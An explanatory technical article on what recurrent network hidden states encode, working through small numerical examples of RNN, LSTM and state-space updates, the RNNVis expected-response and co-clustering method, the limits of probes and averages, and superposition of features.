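# What a recurrent network's hidden state encodes: the many-to-many relation between units and input tokens

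## Recurrent networks, hidden states and what it means to read one

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one token at a time and carries a fixed-size set of numbers, the hidden state, from each token to the next. In text, tokens are words, parts of words or single characters. Once the network has moved past a token, whatever it retains of that token is in the hidden state, mixed with what it retains of all the others. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) describes a recurrent language model as turning each word into a vector, using that vector to update the hidden state, and computing from the new state a probability for every possible next word.

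The hidden state is therefore the place to look for what the network has picked up from a text. It is hard to interpret because each word changes many of its numbers and each number depends on many words.

### Two steps of a small network

The simplest recurrent network has a single equation, which Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, write as

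$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + V x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for the token at step $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state before the network reads that token, and $h_t$ is the state afterwards. The matrix $V$ determines how the token affects the new state, and $W$ determines how the old state does. Training sets both matrices, which then stay the same at every step. The function $f$ acts on each coordinate separately. It is usually tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1.

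Take a state of two numbers and a vocabulary of two words, *dogs* with the vector (1, 0) and *bark* with the vector (0, 1). Let the state start at (0, 0), and let

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1.0 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The network first reads *dogs*. The old state is zero, so only the input contributes, and $V x_1$ is the first column of $V$, (1.0, 0.5). Applying tanh gives $h_1$ = (0.76, 0.46). The network then reads *bark*. The input contributes $V x_2$ = (−0.5, 1.0), and the old state contributes $W h_1$ = (0.61, −0.15). Their sum is (0.11, 0.85), and applying tanh gives $h_2$ = (0.11, 0.69).

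Both words changed both numbers. Reading *bark* lowered the first by 0.65 and raised the second by 0.23. Had *bark* come first, it would have taken the state from zero to (−0.46, 0.76), lowering the first number by 0.46 and raising the second by 0.76. A word's effect on a coordinate depends on the state before the word is read, so Ming and colleagues average over many contexts when they measure the relation.

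A unit is one coordinate of the hidden state. (Strobelt and colleagues call a single coordinate "a hidden state", and other writers call it a neuron or cell.) A direction is a weighted combination of units, such as "the first unit minus half the second". A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that the subject of the sentence is plural. A feature may correspond to one unit or to a direction that combines hundreds of them. The network's output layer uses directions. It has one row of weights for each word in the vocabulary, and a word's score is the sum of all units weighted by that row, plus a constant.

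### Gates, and a linear alternative

Much of the older work on hidden states concerns the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which copes better than the plain network with information that has to last. It carries two vectors, a cell state $c_t$ and a hidden state $h_t$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The sign ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ is what a plain network would have computed from the old hidden state and the new token. The other three vectors are gates, which the network computes from the same inputs and whose values lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ (not the function $f$ above) sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state reaches $h_t$. For example,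 if a cell's value is 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.2 and the candidate is −0.5, the new cell value is 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62. With an output gate of 0.5, the hidden unit's value is 0.5 × tanh(0.62) ≈ 0.28. With an output gate of 0, it is 0, though the cell still holds 0.62. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a forget gate close to 1 preserves a cell's contents over many steps.

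LSTM versions differ in ways that affect how their hidden states should be interpreted. The earliest had no forget gate. Ming and colleagues write the hidden state without the final tanh, and *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) suggests that this function could plausibly be removed. But Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, tested eight variants in 5,400 runs on speech, handwriting and music, and found that the forget gate and the output tanh were the most critical components. Studies also differ in which vector they read, and statements about an LSTM's "hidden units" are often about its cells. Strobelt and colleagues found cell states easier to work with, and Ming and colleagues compute a word's effect on an LSTM from the change in the cell state.

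State-space models, the recurrent networks now common in language modelling, apply no squashing function to the state. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, give the update as

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

where $s_t$ is the state, $A_t$ determines what remains of the old state and $B_t$ how the new token enters. Let $A_t$ simply halve the old state, and let the two words push as they did before. After *dogs* the state is (1.0, 0.5). After *bark* it is (0.5 − 0.5, 0.25 + 1.0), or (0, 1.25). The state is now a plain sum with one term per token, each term shrunk by every step since. The first unit also stands at exactly zero after two words that both moved it, because what was left of one cancelled the other. An idle-looking unit need not be one that nothing has touched.

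Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made the parameters of this update depend on the current token, so that a model can admit one token and pass over another. In the successor Mamba-2, as Lahoti, Li and colleagues set out in *Mamba-3* (2026), $A_t$ comes down to a single number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the whole old state. One step size controls both sides of the update: a larger step forgets faster and gives the current token more weight. The update is therefore linear in the previous state but not in the text, since the tokens also set $A_t$ and $B_t$. (The state in these models is a matrix for each layer, which changes nothing here.)

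### The many-to-many claim in its parts

Ming and colleagues reported from their experiments that an input word generally changes almost every unit and that a unit may respond strongly to a whole set of words. They called this relation many-to-many. Citing their work, *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks* (Shahroudnejad, 2021) lists the relation as one of four reasons why recurrent networks are hard to analyse.

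If $V$ has no zero entries, every token affects every unit to some degree, as in the two-unit network above. Finding that a token changes many units is therefore less surprising than it sounds. The same matrix makes each unit respond to many tokens. The first unit in that network, for example, goes up for *dogs* and down for *bark*. Measurement is needed to determine how large these responses are, how unevenly they are distributed, and whether the words that change a given unit have anything in common.

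The recurrence adds two further relations, both between whole texts and states. First, many past tokens share one state. The pair (0.11, 0.69) combines the contribution of *bark* with what remains of the contribution of *dogs*, and nothing in the two numbers shows which part came from which token. Second, many histories can end in the same state. A one-unit linear network that adds 1 for an opening bracket and subtracts 1 for a closing bracket has state 0 after "()", after "(())" and after a thousand balanced pairs. This is useful for checking whether brackets balance, but it makes it impossible to recover the text from the state alone.

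### Three things "encode" can mean

"The state encodes X" has at least three meanings, and papers switch between them. It can mean that one can predict X from the state. The usual test is a probe, a small model trained to make this prediction from the hidden state alone. It can also mean that X caused the state to take its current value, which one tests by changing X in the input and rerunning the network. Or it can mean that the network uses X, so that its output depends on the part of the state that carries X. Testing this requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the state itself and checking whether the output changes.

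A hidden state can carry information about a token that did not influence it. A language model's state predicts the next token better than chance, but that token cannot have caused the state because the network has not read it yet. Inputs can also influence a state without being recoverable from it. In the bracket counter, every bracket changed the count, but a count of 0 does not show how many brackets there were.

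Prediction without use is the case that causes most trouble in practice. The two-unit network from above can read four different two-word texts, and its final states are these:

| Text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dogs dogs | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| dogs bark | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| bark dogs | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| bark bark | −0.34 | 0.92 |

Give the network an output that answers one question, whether the last word was *dogs*, and let it answer yes when unit 1 is above 0.5. It is right all four times. Now train a probe to find the *first* word. It will succeed perfectly, because unit 2 is below 0.75 whenever the first word was *dogs* and above 0.75 whenever it was *bark*. The state encodes the first word in the sense of prediction, and in the sense of cause too. But the output gives unit 2 no weight. Set unit 2 to any value at all and the answer stays the same. (If the network went on to a third word,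 $W$ would feed unit 2 back into unit 1, and the information might come into use then. Whether a network uses something depends on the step one asks about.)

Trained models also behave like this. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence representations can carry linguistic properties that the task does not need. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) studied Pythia-6.9B, a language model without recurrence, and found that early in training a probe could tell whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's own output reflected it. The paper gives the same explanation as in the toy example, that the probe can use any direction, while the output can use only the difference between its weights for the two competing answers. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined only trials that a model had answered wrongly. In one setting, a probe on the last layer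 still recovered the right answer 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) used both probes and interventions to study puzzle-solving networks that repeatedly update two states. Linear probes could read many task variables from those states, but removing the directions the probes found hurt performance only weakly, or about as much as removing random directions. Interventions on a whole state had much larger effects. So the states matter to the solution, but the directions a probe finds are a poor guide to which parts of a state matter. The weak effect of removing directions is not conclusive, because a network that holds the same information in several places could still work after losing one copy.

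Philosophers have tried to define when a network represents a property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023: the network's activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle get the property wrong. The 2025 paper keeps close versions of the first two and drops the third. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares the concept of representation across several fields, expresses doubt that information counts as a representation if it is merely formatted for a hypothetical decoder and no other part of the system receives it. On either view, a successful probe is not enough to show representation. Probing is still the easiest and most common test, so when a paper reports that a hidden state encodes a property, it is safest to assume only that the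 property can be predicted from that state.

### Transformers, and why the question is current

Most of today's language models are transformers. Each of their attention layers, where a new token draws on all the earlier ones, stores a separate entry for every past token. A recurrent network has no such entries, only a hidden state that all the tokens share. Gu and Dao describe attention as not compressing its context at all, whereas a recurrent model is only as good as the compression in its state. Even in a transformer, the entry for the fifth word is not a clean copy of that word. From the second attention layer on, the layer computes each entry from a vector that already contains information from earlier words.

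Storing a separate entry for each token takes memory that grows with the text, which is why recurrence has returned. Lahoti and colleagues note that recurrent layers such as Mamba-2 are now used in large hybrid models that match pure transformers much more efficiently. One of these hybrids, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, has 23 Mamba-2 layers, 6 attention layers, and 23 layers that do not pass information between tokens, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a hybrid with 120 billion parameters, and its *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion. NVIDIA claims that Ultra generates output up to about six times as fast as comparable open models and credits the hybrid design with a significant part of the gain, though the model has other features that increase speed and the measurements are the company's own.

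Based on the dimensions NVIDIA lists for Ultra, the fixed-size state of one Mamba layer is about 2.1 million numbers, whatever the length of the text. One attention layer stores 512 numbers per token. The Mamba state is larger for texts shorter than 4,096 tokens, and the two are the same size at that length. At the model's limit of a million tokens, the attention layer stores about 512 million numbers.

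A hybrid is also harder to read, because what it retains of an early word may lie in the recurrent states, in the entries its attention layers store, or in both. Wang and Reid read concepts out of the recurrent states of several Mamba models and included the hybrid Nemotron 3.5 as a control. They call their readout of Nemotron incomplete because it omits the attention layers' entries.

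## Measuring which words move which units

Ming and colleagues measured how far each word moves each unit's value, in which direction, and how consistently. They used RNNVis, a program that runs a trained network over ordinary text, records every unit's value after every word, and displays the results.

Image networks allow a more direct method, in which researchers start from a blank image and adjust the pixels until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. Shahroudnejad points out that this hardly works for recurrent networks that read text. Words form a discrete set, so no small adjustment turns one word into another, and a unit's gradient at one step depends on the state at the step before. Averaging over text avoids both problems, but it can only measure what the text contains.

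### The expected response

Ming and colleagues define the network's response to a word as the change in the hidden state when the network reads it, $h_t - h_{t-1}$. Their reason is that a state which starts at zero equals the sum of all its changes, so the changes split an output score among the words. They then average this change over all occurrences of the word. For word $w$ and unit $i$ the expected response is

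$$\hat{s}_i(w) = \frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{t:\,w_t = w}\left(h_{t,i} - h_{t-1,i}\right)$$

where $N_w$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in the text. In the two-unit network described earlier, *bark* changed the state by (−0.65, 0.23) after *dogs* and by (−0.46, 0.76) at the start of a text. If these were its only two occurrences, the expected response to *bark* would be (−0.56, 0.50).

RNNVis describes a unit by listing the words with the largest expected responses, positive or negative. For an LSTM, these responses are changes in the cell state, so a word can cause a large response in a cell whose output gate is closed, and that response has no effect on the prediction at that step.

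In an LSTM with 600 cells per layer, Ming and colleagues sorted the last layer's cells by their expected response to *he*. The cells at both ends of this order also responded strongly to *she*, and *he* and *she* produced similar response patterns across all 600 cells. The preposition *for* produced a very different pattern.

### Grouping words and units together

A table of several hundred units by thousands of words is too large to take in, so Ming and colleagues treat it as a graph, with words on one side, units on the other, and a link between every word and every unit. Each link is weighted by the unit's expected response to the word. They then look for groups of words that link mainly to the same group of units. Their algorithm, spectral co-clustering, comes from *Co-clustering Documents and Words Using Bipartite Spectral Graph Partitioning* (Dhillon, 2001), which developed it to group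 documents and the words in them at the same time.

Here is an invented table of expected responses for four words and four units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| would | −0.1 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| for | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| could | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.5 |

The algorithm needs weights that are not negative, so drop the signs for now. The aim is to split the words and units into two groups of similar total weight, with as little weight as possible on the links that run between the groups. The calculation goes like this:

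1. Divide each entry by the square root of its row total and by the square root of its column total. This stops a word that moves everything, or a unit that everything moves, from dominating. In this table every row and column adds up to 1, so nothing changes.
2. Give the units starting scores that add up to zero, say 1, −1, 0 and 0.
3. Give each word the sum of the units' scores, weighted by the entries in its row. *With* gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, *for* gets 0.2, *would* gets −0.4 and *could* gets −0.2.
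4. Give each unit the sum of the words' scores, weighted by the entries in its column. The four units get 0.20, −0.20, 0.16 and −0.16.
5. Repeat the last two steps. The scores shrink, but only their proportions matter, and these settle down quickly.
6. Put everything with a positive score in one group and everything with a negative score in the other.

Unit 3 started at zero but is grouped with unit 1 after one round, because the same words move both. The final groups are *with*, *for* and units 1 and 3 on one side, and *would*, *could* and units 2 and 4 on the other. The scores converge to the second pair of singular vectors of the scaled table, which Dhillon's algorithm computes directly. The first pair gives every item the same score here, so it can't separate them. For more than two groups, the algorithm uses several further pairs as coordinates and applies k-means, which assigns each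 item to the nearest of a chosen number of centres.

A fifth of the total weight in the example still links the two groups, because *with* also moves units 2 and 4 a little. But the algorithm puts each word and each unit in exactly one group, so a relation that is many-to-many in the table looks one-to-one in the result.

The grouping also depends on how negative responses are handled. Ming and colleagues define the links as signed responses but do not describe how they prepared the negative ones for the algorithm. If we add 0.5 to every entry in the table instead of dropping the signs, the words fall into the same two groups as before, but unit 1 now goes with unit 2, and unit 3 with unit 4. Dropping the signs groups units that respond to the same words, while adding 0.5 groups units that respond in the same direction.

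RNNVis also draws links between groups of units and groups of words, weighted by the average signed response of the units to the words. With the first grouping, the link between units 1 and 3 and the two prepositions has a weight of (0.5 − 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5) / 4 = 0, although these are the strongest responses to the prepositions. With the second grouping, the link between units 1 and 2 and the prepositions has a weight of 0.2.

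### Five language models

Ming and colleagues trained five two-layer language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard benchmark of English text. One is a gated recurrent unit network (GRU), which resembles an LSTM but has only one state vector and two gates. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words.

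| Model | Units per layer | Validation perplexity | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, small | 200 | 118.6 | 115.7 |
| LSTM, medium | 600 | 96.2 | 93.5 |
| LSTM, large | 1,500 | 91.3 | 88.0 |
| Plain recurrent network | 600 | 123.3 | 119.9 |
| GRU | 600 | 119.1 | 116.4 |

Ming and colleagues computed the expected responses on the test text. For the last layer of the small LSTM, they asked for ten groups and hid all links weaker than a fifth of the strongest. Words with similar grammatical functions tended to fall into the same group. One group contained prepositions such as *with*, *for*, *by* and *as*, and another contained the modal verbs *would*, *could*, *should* and *will*. A further group mixed adjectives, determiners and possessive pronouns such as *her* and *its*. They argue that these words belong together because they all help to specify the noun that follows. That is plausible,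 but it is weaker evidence than if they had predicted the group before seeing it.

The group of prepositions had strong links to two separate groups of cells, so the relation was not one-to-one even at this coarse level. It was not one-to-one for single cells either. Cells 48 and 123 both responded to verbs such as *buy* and *sell*, but with opposite signs. A cell whose value falls whenever a certain kind of verb appears is as informative about that kind of verb as one whose value rises.

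Pairs such as *these* and *those*, or *his* and *her*, produced responses that differed only slightly. Similar word vectors alone could explain this, because if two words have nearly the same input vector, the network will respond to them in nearly the same way from any given state, whatever its recurrent weights are. Ming and colleagues conclude that the similarity comes from the way the network updates its state, and not from similar word vectors alone, because they measured it on the states themselves, but that measurement can't separate the two explanations. To separate them, one would have to check whether some pairs have more similar responses than expected from their word vectors.

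Ming and colleagues found much stronger expected responses in the plain network than in the medium LSTM. When they gave both models the sentence "The company said it planned to offer a number of common shares in exchange", the plain network changed its state more at each word. Its response to *offer* also varied more across contexts in the test text. They suggest that updating its cells less readily helps the LSTM retain information for longer.

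This fits what the forget gate does, but the comparison has weaknesses. The plain network's numbers are changes in hidden units, which tanh keeps between −1 and 1, while the LSTM's are changes in cells, which have no such limit, so the scales differ. The GRU is a harder case for the explanation. Ming and colleagues found that the shape and range of its responses were closer to the LSTM's, and they offer this as a possible reason why GRUs and LSTMs perform similarly. But in their own results, the GRU's test perplexity of 116.4 is much closer to the plain network's 119.9 than to the 93.5 of the LSTM of the same size.

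A smaller study used LSTMs trained on about a million words of Shakespeare. In the version with 512 cells per layer, *hath*, *dost* and *art* fell into the same group as *have*, *do* and *are*. Most pairs of an old and a modern word had similar responses, but *thou* and *you* did not. A specialist in classical literature suggested this was because *thou* was singular and informal. Responses were sparser in the second layer, where words strongly moved fewer units than in the first, and the second layer's word groups were more consistent.

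These findings are all about small models from 2017. RNNVis could display about two thousand units in up to twenty groups, a tiny fraction of the state of one Mamba layer in a large hybrid model of 2026. The findings also rest on what people saw in the displays. The two experts who explored the models were co-authors of the paper, which reports no numerical score for the quality of the groups.

### Sentiment, and the word "though"

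In a second case study, Ming and colleagues trained a GRU with a single layer of 50 units to tell positive from negative restaurant reviews. They used 20,000 Yelp reviews, each under 100 words, and the model classified 88.6% of the test reviews correctly. They then sorted the words and the units into two groups each. One group of words was negative, including *never* and *not*, and the other was positive, including *love*, *awesome* and *helpful*. The values of the units in each group rose for one kind of word and fell for the other.

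The measure was good enough to expose a fault in the training data. Some strongly negative words, including *bad* and *worst*, did not appear in the display even though the reviews contained them, so the researchers checked the data and found about three positive reviews for every negative one. They balanced the data by repeating negative reviews and retrained the model. The missing words appeared, and test accuracy rose to 91.9%, although the two accuracies are not strictly comparable if the balancing also changed the test reviews. In interviews, four machine learning and visualization researchers compared the two models in RNNVis, and all four guessed correctly which was better.

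In the new model, *worst* and *excellent* produced nearly opposite responses, with the units that fell for one rising for the other. Whether an algorithm can separate such words depends on how it treats signs. For example, two units might respond to *excellent* with (+0.5, −0.5) and to *worst* with (−0.5, +0.5). If the signs are dropped, both words become (0.5, 0.5) and no algorithm could separate them. Adding 0.5 to every entry instead gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are as different as they can be. The clean separation of positive from negative words suggests that Ming and colleagues kept the signs in some form.

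Ming and colleagues also gave the model the sentence "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" and a version with the two clauses swapped, so that the complaint came first. At *though*, the units that rise for negative words increased much more in the first sentence than in the second. The model had not yet read the second half of either sentence, so the difference can only come from the words before *though*. They conclude that the model had learned to treat the same word differently depending on context.

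There is a simpler explanation that they do not rule out. A GRU computes its new state as a mixture of the old state and a candidate, so the change in a unit is

$$h_t - h_{t-1} = z_t \odot (\tilde{h}_t - h_{t-1})$$

where the gate $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and $\tilde{h}_t$ is the candidate. Suppose that one of these units stands at −0.6 after "I love the food" and at +0.4 after "The staff is not helpful". Suppose also that *though* has no sentiment of its own, and in both sentences gives a candidate of 0 and a gate of 0.5. The unit then rises by 0.3 in the first sentence and falls by 0.2 in the second. This looks like a response to contrast, but the word has only moved the unit halfway back to neutral. One could test this by putting *and* in place of *though*. If *and* produced the same difference, the result would say little about how the model handles contrast.

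### Where the average misleads

The same arithmetic causes a more general problem with the expected response. Take a unit that loses 10% of its value at every step, and a word that has no effect on it. If the unit averages 0.8 when the word arrives, it will average 0.72 afterwards, so the word's expected response is −0.08 even though it had no effect. A different word that adds 0.08 to the unit would have an expected response of zero, and would wrongly appear to have no effect.

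Subtracting a constant from all the responses would help only partly. The changes in a unit over a whole text add up to its last value minus its first, so in a long text the falls must nearly balance the rises. If one word in ten refills the unit and the other nine have no effect, the refilling word gets +0.72 on average and the other nine get −0.08 each. Subtracting −0.08 from every response would correct for this only if all words occurred in similar contexts. A word that usually comes when the unit is at 0.9 gets −0.09, and one that usually comes when it is at 0.1 gets −0.01. Even after the subtraction, these two words would seem to differ in effect just because they tend to occur in different contexts.

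In an LSTM one can separate the loss from the gain exactly, by rearranging the equation for the cell state:

$$c_t - c_{t-1} = (f_t - 1)\odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

The first term is what the cell loses and the second is what it adds. Averaging only the second term removes the false response to ignored words, but it also misses words that work by erasing a cell, because the network computes the forget gate $f_t$ partly from the current word. A cleaner test runs the network twice from the state just before the word, once with that word and once with a different one, and compares the results. Any loss that would have happened with either word then cancels out.

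Averaging can also hide a response. If a word raises a unit by 0.4 in one kind of context and lowers it by 0.4 in another, equally common kind, the word's expected response is zero. A word that adds 0.05 in every context would rank above it, even though the first word may be more interesting because the unit combines it with something the network read earlier.

When users select a word, RNNVis shows how each unit's responses vary around the average, but its groups depend only on the averages. *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states* (2021) instead measures how far the whole state jumps at each word. In one positive film review, *wonderfully*, *strong* and *fascinating* caused particularly large jumps. Rises and falls cannot cancel in this measure, since a rise of 0.4 and a fall of 0.4 both count as 0.4. But the distance does not show which units moved, and it includes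 ordinary decay.

Rare words cause the opposite error. Suppose a word's true effect is +0.4 half the time and −0.4 the other half, and it occurs only four times in the text. The chance that all four changes have the same sign is one in eight, and the average is then +0.4 or −0.4. Such accidents will tend to appear in a list of the words with the largest averages. Ming and colleagues note that the estimate needs enough data, but they set no minimum number of occurrences in their description of the method.

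A co-cluster shows that certain words in a particular text tend, on average, to change certain units in similar ways when the network reads them. For the prepositions and modal verbs, this is a real regularity that the researchers did not build in, and the models were not trained on grammar as such. But a unit grouped with the prepositions is not necessarily a preposition detector, because it may also respond to words in other groups, and some of its apparent responses may be decay. The groups also do not show how long a change lasts after the word has passed, or whether the network's output depends on the change, which can only be tested by intervening on the units.

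### From words to measurements

Some recurrent networks take numbers as input instead of words. In *Visual Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Network on Multi-dimensional Time-series Forecast*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied networks that predict air pollution in Hong Kong from hourly records of pollutants and weather. They divided the area around each target location into 40 zones by distance and direction. Each input variable is one kind of measurement in one zone, such as the nitrogen dioxide level up to 10 kilometres to the east. The networks have hundreds of these inputs, and most have 100 hidden units.

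The expected response does not carry over directly to hourly readings. Each step in a text has a single word, so we can collect all the steps at which *for* occurs. But every hour has a sulphur dioxide reading, along with all the other readings, so Shen and colleagues instead sort the hours by the value of one input into the lowest quarter, the middle half and the highest quarter. They then compare the distribution of a unit's values in each group with its distribution over all hours.

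The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures the difference as the largest gap between two cumulative distributions at any value. For example, if a unit is below zero in 50% of all hours but in only 20% of the hours with high sulphur dioxide, the gap at zero is 0.3. The strength of the relation between the unit and the input is the largest statistic among the three sets. A gap too small to pass a significance test counts as zero. In one network, the values of unit 92 differed clearly between low and high levels of fine particles (PM2.5) but looked the same at all levels of sulphur dioxide. Unit 93 was more sensitive to sulphur dioxide.

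This measure handles both failure cases above. If a unit ignores an input, and nothing related to that input affects the unit either, its values have the same distribution in all three sets, however fast it decays. If an input pushes a unit up in some hours and down in others, the distribution becomes wider, which the statistic can detect even when the average stays the same. But the result has no sign, so it shows that a unit and an input are related, not whether the unit rises or falls when the input increases.

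Correlated inputs are a more serious problem. Suppose a unit responds only to PM2.5, and the level of larger particles (PM10) always rises and falls with it. The three sets of hours are then the same for both inputs, so the unit gets the same score for both, although it does not respond to PM10. Correlation over time has a similar effect, because pollution this hour resembles pollution an hour ago, and a unit that holds only older readings will also appear related to the current one. The significance test does not help much. With 50,000 hours in one set and 200,000 in total, any gap above about 0.006 counts as significant, and the test wrongly treats neighbouring hours as independent.

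Shen and colleagues also tested whether spectral co-clustering suited their data. They scored each method with the silhouette coefficient, which runs from −1 to +1 and is high when items lie close to their own group and far from the others. Co-clustering scored low, which they attribute to its matching each group of inputs with exactly one group of units. Grouping inputs and units separately scored better, with 12 groups of inputs and 10 groups of units. The comparison somewhat favours the separate methods, because they use the same distances as the score, while co-clustering minimizes the links it cuts. Separate grouping also lets one group of units connect to several groups of inputs, which better suits a many-to-many relation.

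In the resulting display, the temperature readings from different zones formed one group and the humidity readings another. PM2.5 and PM10 always appeared together. The pollution researchers who worked with the team explained that the two come from the same sources and are highly correlated. This correlation makes the group reasonable, but it also means that a network using only one of the two could have produced it.

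The changes during training are better evidence about the network itself. Shen and colleagues saved one network at several stages of training. After 5 passes through the data, nearly all the readings of sea-level pressure, station pressure and dew point were in a single group. After 40 passes, that group had split in two. The weather records and their correlations were the same both times, so unless the grouping method was reacting to very small differences, the split came from a change in how the hidden units responded.

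## Three reasons why one unit responds to many tokens

A table of words and units can show that a unit responds to several unrelated words, but not why. The network may store two features in separate directions, with the unit's axis lying between them. It may store more features than it has units, so that features have to share units. Or the unit may respond to a combination of words, which a table of single words cannot represent. Researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated features polysemantic in all three cases, but the cause determines what one can still read from the hidden state.

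### Separate features that do not line up with the units

Let $a$ be 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be 1 inside a quotation and 0 outside it. A network with two units might store them as

$$h = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(a - b,\; a + b)$$

A plural subject alone gives the state (0.71, 0.71), a quotation alone gives (−0.71, 0.71), and the two together give (0, 1.41). Both units respond to both features, so a list of the words that change unit 1's value would include plural nouns and quotation marks.

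Both features can still be recovered exactly from the two units. The sum of the two units, divided by √2, is $a$, and unit 2 minus unit 1, divided by √2, is $b$. The two feature directions are at right angles to each other, turned by 45° from the axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a 45° rotation like this one to argue that polysemantic responses depend on the coordinate system, since rotating the state leaves the angles between feature directions unchanged.

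Features can be read exactly even if their directions are not at right angles. If $a$ has the direction (1, 0) and $b$ has (0.6, 0.8), the state is $(a + 0.6b,\ 0.8b)$. Dividing unit 2 by 0.8 gives $b$, and subtracting 0.75 times unit 2 from unit 1 gives $a$. The only condition is that no feature's direction is a weighted sum of the others, so there can be no more features than units.

We can test whether the features have separate directions by fitting a linear readout for each feature and checking it on texts where the other features are also present. If the readouts stay accurate, the directions are separate, even if individual units appear to mix the features.

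The test assumes we know what the features are. If we called $a - b$ and $a + b$ the features instead, each unit would have exactly one. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat "cat" and "car" as features and their sum or difference as mixtures, but they admit they aren't confident in any definition of a feature. Their working definition is a property that would reliably get its own neuron in a large enough network, which they call slightly circular. We can use grammar to decide that plural subjects are a feature, but the choice is much less clear for a feature nobody has named.

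One reason training produces such a mixture, even when the network has room to keep the features apart, is that nothing discourages it. *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) studied networks that keep running totals of several input signals. Every signal fed into every unit, and every output drew on every unit, so training made each unit carry information about all the totals. When each signal had its own set of units for both input and output, the mixing disappeared. Relaxing this restriction on either the inputs or the outputs brought it back. Neither performance nor the course of learning changed significantly, so these networks did not need the mixing to do their task.

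### More features than units

If we delete unit 2 from the example, the state is reduced to a single number for two features, $a - b$ apart from the factor of √2. Unit 1 responds exactly as before, so no measurement on that unit alone can distinguish this case from the rotated one. But the state is now 0 for a plural subject inside a quotation, the same as when neither feature is present.

Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, in directions that overlap. It can work if the features rarely occur together. Suppose a unit stores two features as $h = a - b$. The readout for $a$ is ReLU($h$) and the readout for $b$ is ReLU(−$h$), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. These readouts are right unless both features are present. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are present about once in 10,000 steps, and the readouts explain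 99% of each feature's variance. Shi and colleagues find that this share approaches 100% as the features become rarer, while no linear readout explains more than half. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

Five features fit into two dimensions as a pentagon, with their directions 72° apart. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.31 and the other pairs by cos 144° = −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, the state lies along its direction, and the readouts are these:

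| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the state | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Subtract 0.31, then apply ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is a linear readout, and it is wrong for all four absent features. These errors are interference. ReLU removes the negative errors, and the subtraction removes the small positive ones. The subtraction also shrinks the values of features that are present. If feature 1 is present with value 0.5, its final readout is only 0.28.

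Errors are worse when two features are present at once. If features 1 and 2 are both present with value 1, each has a readout of 1.45, which is too high but still identifies the right features. If features 1 and 3 are both present with value 1, their sum points in the direction of feature 2, with length 0.62. The readout is then 0.45 for feature 2, which is absent, and 0 for the two features that are present. If feature 2 can also occur alone with value 0.62, it produces the same hidden state, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

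How much this matters depends on the features' sparsity, or how rarely each one is present. If each of the five is present 1% of the time, two or more occur together at about 0.1% of steps. If each is present 30% of the time, two or more occur together at 47% of steps.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training produces such arrangements. Their model compresses a list of features into fewer dimensions and reconstructs the list with a ReLU readout. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the model stored only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version with a linear readout never stored more features than it had dimensions, because interference from each extra feature would have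 added more error than storing the feature removed.

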